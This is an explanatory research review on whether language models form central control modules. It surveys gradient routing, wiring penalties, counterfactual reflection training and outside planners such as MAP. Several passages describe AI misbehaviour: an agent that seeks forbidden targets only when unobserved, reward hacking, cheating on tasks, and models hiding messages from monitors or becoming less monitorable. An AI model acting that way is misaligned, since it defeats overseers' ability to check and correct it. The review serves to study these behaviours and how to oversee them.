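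Su and colleagues also studied what the super experts do. In Qwen3, they sit in three successive layers near the start of the model. When they process the first token of a text, they produce values of up to 744, 540 and 430, far larger than those from any other expert involved in this process. These values stay in the residual stream and cause attention heads in later layers to direct most of their attention to the first token. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head's attention must add up to 100%, so one common explanation is that the sink harmlessly absorbs attention when the head has no relevant information to collect from other tokens. Turning off the super experts reduced attention to the sink by about 90%, and the heads presumably mixed in information from tokens they would normally have ignored.

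This mechanism is much the same for every text. The same experts were super experts whether the input was web pages, mathematics or code, and they remained so after post-training. A signal that hardly differs between a request to translate and a request to add cannot determine which task the model does, so the super experts fail the selection criterion, even though the model needs them to work.

The damage was probably uneven because some tasks need longer answers, which is a simpler explanation than a loss of control. A multiple-choice answer takes one good prediction, whereas a long solution takes hundreds in a row, and one bad step can spoil the rest. After the removal, Qwen3 repeated itself on nearly every harder mathematics problem until it reached the maximum length.

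Ordinary mixture-of-experts designs don't rule out a controller outside the experts. All the experts in a layer share attention heads and write to the same residual stream, so a signal carrying the current goal could reach all of them.

### Sending lessons to chosen weights

Gradient routing leaves a network's calculations alone and changes only where it learns. In its simplest form, it adds one factor to the formula for gradient descent:

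w ← w − η · m · ∂L/∂w

The factor m depends on both the weight and the training example. To confine virology to a reserved part of the network, a developer sets m to 0 for every weight outside that part whenever the text is about viruses, and to 1 otherwise. The whole network still processes the text, but only the reserved part learns from it. After training, the developer can delete that part.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters so that what it learned from 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", went to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons initially did a lot of damage, raising the model's error by 1.69 on biological texts and 1.94 on ordinary ones. They then trained it briefly on ordinary text, followed by two biological examples to test how easily it would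 relearn the subject. Afterwards, its error was still 0.18 above the original level on biological texts, compared with 0.03 on ordinary ones. The neurons had therefore held a good deal of what the model had learned about biology, along with things it needed for ordinary text.

The error on biological texts remained higher even when the researchers left the 20 tokens out of the calculation, so the effect extended beyond those tokens. In another experiment, they routed what the model learned from the single token "California" to one number in the residual stream. That number also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed.

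Once the reserved part of the network has learned something useful, it also helps to predict related unlabelled text. This lowers the error on that text, which reduces the pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. In a small model trained on children's stories, they tried to remove the ability to write about forests. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, gradient routing removed more of this ability than training from scratch without the labelled stories. It also made the model worse at the other stories, and this harm grew as they routed more text.

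In one of their experiments, which concerned goals instead of knowledge, an agent moved around a grid of 25 squares, one containing a diamond and another a ghost. The researchers wanted it to go only to diamonds. In most episodes the training procedure could not tell which one the agent had reached, but the agent could see whether anyone was checking. Trained with ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid ghosts when someone was checking and to seek out nearby ghosts otherwise.

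The agent trained with gradient routing had two experts and a gate that set how much each one counted. When a checked episode ended at a diamond, only the diamond expert learned from it, and the gate learned to favour that expert. Checked episodes that ended at a ghost trained the ghost expert and the gate in the same way. After training, the researchers ignored the gate and used only the diamond expert. With checks on 5% of squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained in other ways with six times as many checks.

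This is a good way to control an agent with two known goals, but the agent still had a selector, which was the gate. The designers chose where to put the gate, and the researchers then did the selecting themselves. The researchers also point out that the method needs the remaining part to behave sensibly by itself, which won't always be true.

Later methods mostly improve the separation:

- *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) blocks updates to the weights themselves, whereas Cloud and colleagues blocked the error signal on its way through the network, which also disturbed the learning of other weights. When the model processes ordinary text, the method switches the reserved part off, so that the rest learns to manage without it.
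- *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves dangerous knowledge into removable experts of an existing mixture-of-experts model. For ordinary text, it sets the router's scores for those experts to minus infinity, so the router never picks them. The other experts gradually lose the dangerous knowledge they already had.
- Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add extra neurons to every layer, with a separate group for each category of dangerous knowledge. A developer could switch a group on for a trusted laboratory and off for everyone else. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, one model with switches came close to several models that had each trained without one of the categories. Anthropic, which took part in the research, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in its products.
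- *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) does without human labels. It sorts the training texts into groups by meaning and gives each group its own block of weights.

All four deal with knowledge. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in ways its trainers did not intend. It reports that the method sometimes fails to remove the behaviour.

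Gradient routing would be difficult to use against a central control module, because a developer has to label the examples that teach the unwanted ability. Texts about viruses are easy to pick out, but a control module would learn a little from the examples for every task. Developers could instead give each kind of task its own block of weights to try to prevent any block from serving them all, but parts that the tasks still shared, such as attention heads, could then become the controller. Gradient routing looks more promising for creating a control module in a known location. If developers routed examples that require a change of goal to one reserved part of the network, absorption might draw other goal-related processing there too.

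### Wiring costs and bottlenecks

In the experiments with simulated evolution, a cost for connections was enough to produce modules. Liu, Gan and Tegmark brought this idea to gradient descent in *Seeing is Believing* (2023), under the name brain-inspired modular training. They gave every neuron a position on a plane and added the length of its connections to the training error:

total error = task error + λ · Σ d · |w|

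Here d is the length of a connection, |w| is the size of its weight, and λ sets the strength of the wiring penalty. A weight of 0.5 over a distance of 4 adds the same penalty as a weight of 2 over a distance of 1.

Gradient descent can shrink a heavily penalised weight but cannot move a neuron, so the method also swaps neurons within a layer when this lowers the wiring penalty. Suppose neuron A is at position 1 and has a weight of 0.8 to a neuron at position 4 in the next layer, while neuron B is at position 4 and has a weight of 0.6 to a neuron at position 1. If only sideways distance counts, the two connections add 3 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 4.2 to the penalty. If A and B swap places and keep their connections, they add 0, and the network still computes the same thing. Without these swaps, the penalty did not produce tidy networks.

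With them, the modules were clear enough to see in a drawing of the network. When a formula had the form f(g(x), h(y)), for example, one group of neurons calculated g, another calculated h, and a third combined the results. The tasks were small, covering simple formulas, classification, and arithmetic with remainders, and it is not yet known whether the method would work in a large language model. Training also has to balance the penalty against the task error, so a high λ would make the network more orderly but less accurate.

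A wiring penalty should discourage dense connections between distant parts of a network, but it would not necessarily prevent a controller from forming. The penalty depends on a connection's strength as well as its length. A controller like the one in the Stroop network only has to favour one process over another, and a few weak connections to each process might be enough.

Helm-Burger, in *Bottlenecks in the Brain*, proposes a network design that restricts the connections between parts, so that each function would stay in one place. The restrictions would resemble the surprisingly narrow channels that maps of the human brain show between some regions. He reports no test of the design, and says its benefits depend on it proving competitive with existing models.

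Béna and Goodman's modules specialised weakly, which suggests that the channels would have to be very narrow. Narrow channels could hurt a language model, which often has to combine grammar, facts and reasoning in one sentence. They could also encourage centralisation, because if all the parts have to communicate through one small channel, whatever determines its contents strongly influences the rest.

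### Changing what the workspace contains

Gurnee and colleagues accepted that Claude models have a workspace and tried to influence what it contains. Their experiments had shown that a model reasons silently with representations of words it might say later. If so, training a model to say different things when asked about a situation should also change how it thinks in that situation when nobody asks. They call this method counterfactual reflection training.

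For example, during training, someone might interrupt a model halfway through a task in which it could cheat, and ask it to reflect. The model learns to answer with a set of ethical principles, but the training never shows it how to finish the task honestly. In the test, the model works on such tasks without interruption.

The model's behaviour improved in the uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space while it worked. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that removing these representations largely reversed the improvement. This is much better evidence than the words' appearance alone, because a model could learn to represent "honest" without acting on it. But as in the blackmail experiment, removing the representations may also have changed what the model wrote, which may in turn have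 changed its behaviour.

This method depends on the workspace instead of preventing it. It does not limit the network's size or wiring, so it may reduce capability less than the other methods, but that would need its own test. Filling the workspace with trained ethical words might also make it less useful for identifying a model's actual goals.

### Untested ways to discourage a centre

Earlier experiments suggest three other changes that might make a central control module less likely, but none tried them on a large language model for this purpose. Developers could train sets of small language models that differ in only one of these ways, then compare how many unrelated goals depend on the same parts of each model.

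Recurrence let Wang and colleagues' agents keep track of which action was currently being rewarded. A developer trying to prevent a central control module could therefore avoid designs that let a language model reason silently by feeding its internal state back into itself. This would not be enough, because the Claude models developed a workspace without such loops.

Limiting the number of layers would go further, since it limits how many steps a model can take before it writes something. In the silent calculation that went from 21 to 42, one step took about 8% of the model's depth, and the workspace covers about 54% of it. Very roughly, that leaves room for six or seven steps, and a model with half as many layers might have room for only three, though other steps may take more or fewer layers. The smaller model would probably be worse at questions with several hidden steps, which suffered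 most when researchers suppressed the J-space. It could partly make up for this by writing out its steps, as the original model did in school mathematics. Its answers would then be slower, and some of its control might move into the text, where people could at least read it.

Training a model on a narrower mixture of tasks might make it less centralised. Hubinger and colleagues expect general planning to be useful when tasks are diverse, and Rougier and colleagues' prefrontal layer learned more general rules from four tasks than from two. A model trained only to translate would have little use for a part that chooses between translating and adding. But the network trained on two tasks also did far worse on new pictures, so a narrower model might be worse at handling anything new. Fewer tasks would also mean less interference between them. If interference makes neurons specialise, as Han and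 colleagues suggest, a narrower model might also be less modular.

**Rewards that come sooner.** In reinforcement learning, a number γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count:

total = r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃ + …

A reward that comes ten steps later keeps 90% of its value when the discount factor γ is 0.99 but only about 0.1% when γ is 0.5, so at 0.5 training does little to reinforce plans that take ten steps. Developers could also reward each small step and avoid tasks that take hours. The best evidence that these choices matter is Kobayashi and colleagues' agent, which needed its metacontroller when the only reward came at the end of a long sequence. A network trained with short horizons would have less use for such a controller, but it would probably also be bad at long projects, such as writing and testing a large program.

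Shorter horizons could affect only what reinforcement learning adds, so they would not remove a workspace that had already formed during pretraining, as Claude's did.

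## Placing planning and coordination outside the model

Developers can also leave a model's design and training unchanged and use an ordinary program to control when the model proposes a step, when it checks one and when it stops. If this works, the model may need less internal control, and people can read everything that passes between the model and the program.

The Modular Agentic Planner (MAP), which Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) presented in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, copies this arrangement from the prefrontal cortex. It began with the finding that models of the GPT-4 era, when planning a route through a building, often went between rooms that had no connecting door, although they could tell the door was missing when asked about it separately. *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, the version published in *Nature Communications*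 in 2025, concludes that models could often perform the separate functions of planning but struggled to coordinate them.

### Six copies of GPT-4

MAP has six modules. Each is a copy of GPT-4 with its own instructions and usually two or three examples.

| Module | Job | Brain region with a similar role |
|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | Sets a subgoal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
| Actor | Proposes moves | None named |
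| Monitor | Rejects moves that break the rules, and explains why | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | Works out the result of a move | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many moves remain | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Orchestrator | Judges whether the goal has been reached | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

One of the tests was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers replaced the disks with numbers in three lists, so that GPT-4 could not rely on descriptions of the puzzle in its training data. Only the last number in a list can move, and only to a list whose numbers are all smaller.

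Suppose that list A contains 0, 1 and 2, and that all three have to end up in list C in the same order. MAP could solve this as follows:

1. The TaskDecomposer works out that 0 has to reach C first, so 1 and 2 must get out of the way. It sets the subgoal of having 0 in A, and 1 and 2 in B.
2. The Actor proposes moving 1 to B. The Monitor rejects this because 2 comes after 1 in the list. The Actor then proposes moving 2 to B or to C, and the Monitor accepts both.
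3. The Predictor works out the lists after each move. The Actor proposes two further moves from each result, which gives four possible positions.
4. The Evaluator estimates how far each position is from the subgoal, and the program picks the first move that leads to the best one.

| First move | Second move | A | B | C | Moves left to subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to B | 1 to C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
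| 2 to B | 2 to C | 0, 1 | | 2 | 2 |
| 2 to C | 1 to B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 to C | 2 to B | 0, 1 | 2 | | 3 |

The program therefore moves 2 to C and searches again from there. After two more moves (1 to B, 2 to B), the Orchestrator reports that the subgoal has been reached, and MAP switches to the final goal. Four more moves complete the puzzle, for a total of seven, the minimum possible.

The last column gives exact distances, but MAP's Evaluator used a rule of thumb that GPT-4 had suggested. The rule counts how many places each number is from its correct position in a list, and adds a penalty p for each number in the wrong list. This gives the first and third rows the same score, 1 + p, although one position is three moves from the subgoal and the other only one. MAP breaks ties at random, so if the Evaluator followed the rule exactly, MAP could choose the wrong first move. In one run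 that Mondal and colleagues examined, MAP failed on six of 24 problems. The Actor and the Evaluator both made mistakes in all six, while the Monitor, Predictor and Orchestrator made none.

### MAP's scores

The researchers compared MAP with other ways of using GPT-4. Chain of thought gives the model examples with written reasoning, multi-agent debate has several copies discuss an answer, and tree of thought searches through partial plans.

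| Method | Three disks solved | Four disks solved | Illegal moves, three disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 11% | 2% | 30% |
| GPT-4, two examples | 46% | 1% | 12% |
| Chain of thought | 42% | 5% | 22% |
| Multi-agent debate | 25% | 1% | 24% |
| Tree of thought | 6% | 0% | 14% |
| MAP | 74% | 24% | 0% |

MAP's advantage varied between tasks. It found 95% of the four-step routes through a building, compared with 47% for chain of thought. On questions such as whether Aristotle owned a laptop, it scored 87.7% and chain of thought 84.7%. When the rewards in the building changed after the model had planned a route, MAP did slightly worse than GPT-4 with examples.

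Ablations on three-disk problems show that each module contributed. MAP solved 50% of the problems without the TaskDecomposer, 32% without the search and 27% without the Monitor. Without the Monitor, 31% of its moves were illegal. MAP made about 43 calls to GPT-4 per problem.

People also supplied some of the planning. The TaskDecomposer's instructions explained a well-known strategy for the puzzle, although giving the same strategy to GPT-4 with chain of thought raised its score only from 42% to 50%. The researchers chose which modules to use for each task, leaving out the search in one and the TaskDecomposer in another.

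The Orchestrator only answers yes or no, while the program around the modules directs them by calling them in a largely fixed order. MAP's controller is therefore easy to locate and works on several kinds of task, but people did much of the selection when they set it up. The model still has to do some selecting. Given the same three lists, GPT-4 must propose a move under the Actor's instructions and judge one under the Monitor's. Outside coordination leaves the model less to keep track of over a long task, but the model still fully needs whatever lets it follow an instruction.

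### What newer models do unaided

Language models have become much better at planning, the weakness that MAP was built to correct. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning problems to solve without tools and checked every plan with a program. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234 within its limits of time and memory. When the researchers replaced all the meaningful names in the problems with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 and GPT-5 solved 152.

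In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on PlanBench, a benchmark that Mondal and colleagues had also used. In the system built by La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, language-model agents translate the problem into a formal description, and a conventional planning program solves it. The two studies used different samples and scoring methods, so the comparison in the table is rough.

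| System | Logistics | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 in MAP | 24% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 49.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with agents and planning program | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini-3-flash alone | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Gemini-3-flash with agents and planning program | 97.5% | 97.3% |

Outside help made a large difference to GPT-5.4 and almost none to Gemini-3-flash, so its value now depends heavily on the model.

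Reasoning models still have trouble with long puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six of them, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle with adjustable difficulty. Accuracy was high on easier puzzles, then fell abruptly as difficulty increased, often by more than 50%. They interpret this as a sign that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb.

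But a model that follows the right procedure would also fail abruptly if it made occasional slips. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so if each move is correct with probability p,

chance of a perfect solution = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

With p = 0.999, this is 88% for seven disks, 36% for ten and 2% for twelve. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that the collapse on a version of this puzzle fits an accumulation of small random errors. If such errors are the main problem, a checker like MAP's Monitor could remain useful even for a model that plans well. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) points out that twenty disks take just over a million moves, and that a model that must get every step right will almost surely fail on a long enough task.

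Utsho and colleagues also found that improvements on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others. This is harder to explain by random slips than their other main finding. One would expect it from separately learned planning habits, but not from one general planner.

### Three places to put control

MAP is an example of what *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls a Cartesian agent, after Descartes's division between mind and body. A trained model produces text, and a program around it turns the text into actions. The program also stores memories, grants permissions and determines when to retry or stop. Information about any of this reaches the model only if the program puts it into words. The paper compares this design with two alternatives.

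Bounded services have little autonomy. The model plans, forecasts or checks people's work, but people decide what to do, at least formally. They may stop checking advice that is usually good, and a model that can't act may still influence people who can. Overconfident or biased advice could also do harm on a large scale.

Cartesian agents can act through tools, while their developers log each action and block some of them. But these agents are somewhat less robust, because a small change to the wording of a prompt or the format of a memory can change their behaviour, and errors build up over long tasks. This sensitivity also makes oversight harder, because a poorly designed program can hide some of a model's abilities until a minor fix reveals them.

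Integrated agents learn to manage their own memory, recover from errors and decide when to stop. They might be the most autonomous and robust where they get plenty of feedback, but they are harder to oversee because fewer important decisions pass through a point where someone could inspect or block them. They are also difficult and expensive to train.

This comparison is an argument about design, and no experiment has compared the three approaches directly. It does show that moving control outside a model has drawbacks even when it works.

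### Control in plain language

Herd, who has studied executive function in the brain for about twenty years, argued for placing control outside the model in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023). He discussed programs such as AutoGPT, which take a goal from the user, ask a language model to divide it into subgoals, and keep asking whether each one is complete. He argued that in an ordinary conversation, the user does this work by judging each answer and deciding what to ask next.

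Because the goals, plans and memories in such a system are written in English, people can read them. If someone asks for a cheap holiday and the system adds the subgoal "find the user's bank password", a reader can spot the problem without knowing anything about neurons. A developer can also add "avoid harm" to the goals, make the program repeat it regularly and have the system alert a person when a plan might conflict with it.

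Herd acknowledges that the model may do important processing that does not appear in its written output, and that training might encourage it to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. A capable system would also write far more than anyone could read, so people would need other tools to find the dangerous parts.

### Whether control stays outside

In 2023 Herd thought that language models had little or no executive function of their own. Since then, models have taken over much of what the surrounding programs used to do. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large improvement in planning probably came from training on problems that require reasoning. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes the same trend in agents. When trained by reward on long sequences of tool use, they learn for themselves which tool to choose, what to remember, how to recover and when to stop. The paper predicts that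 this will continue unless developers deliberately resist it. Some developers want the trend to continue. In a talk also called *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, Momennejad presented MAP as a blueprint for future systems with its functions built in.

If a developer trained MAP's modules together, using one set of weights, and rewarded them only for solving the puzzle, training could change the model but not the program around it. An Actor that considered the consequences of a move before proposing it would earn more rewards, so training would favour planning inside the Actor. The Monitor would have fewer and fewer moves to reject. The log would still list every move but would no longer show how the system chose it.

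Reasoning models write out much of their planning, which can be informative. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it had recognised Sokoban even when random strings replaced the names. But a written explanation can be plausible yet have little to do with the answer, and the experiments on Claude's workspace showed that a model can use intermediate results it never writes down. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports decreased monitorability, meaning that the model's reasoning is less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

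Training each module separately on its own short task might keep more of the control outside the models. For example, a Monitor rewarded only for spotting illegal moves would gain little reward from learning to plan. Mondal and colleagues suggest training smaller models jointly as modules. This might produce better plans, but it would also give the modules more opportunity to learn to do each other's work. Separate training would not remove anything the models had already learned in pretraining.

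Developers could measure how much a model learns to plan internally when it has an outside planner. They would train two copies of the model on the same long tasks, one with the planner and one without, then remove the planner and compare how well the copies plan alone. If the copy trained with the planner did nearly as well as the other, the planner had not kept it from learning to plan. Developers could then use ablations to test whether that ability depended on one shared part of the model or on many parts.
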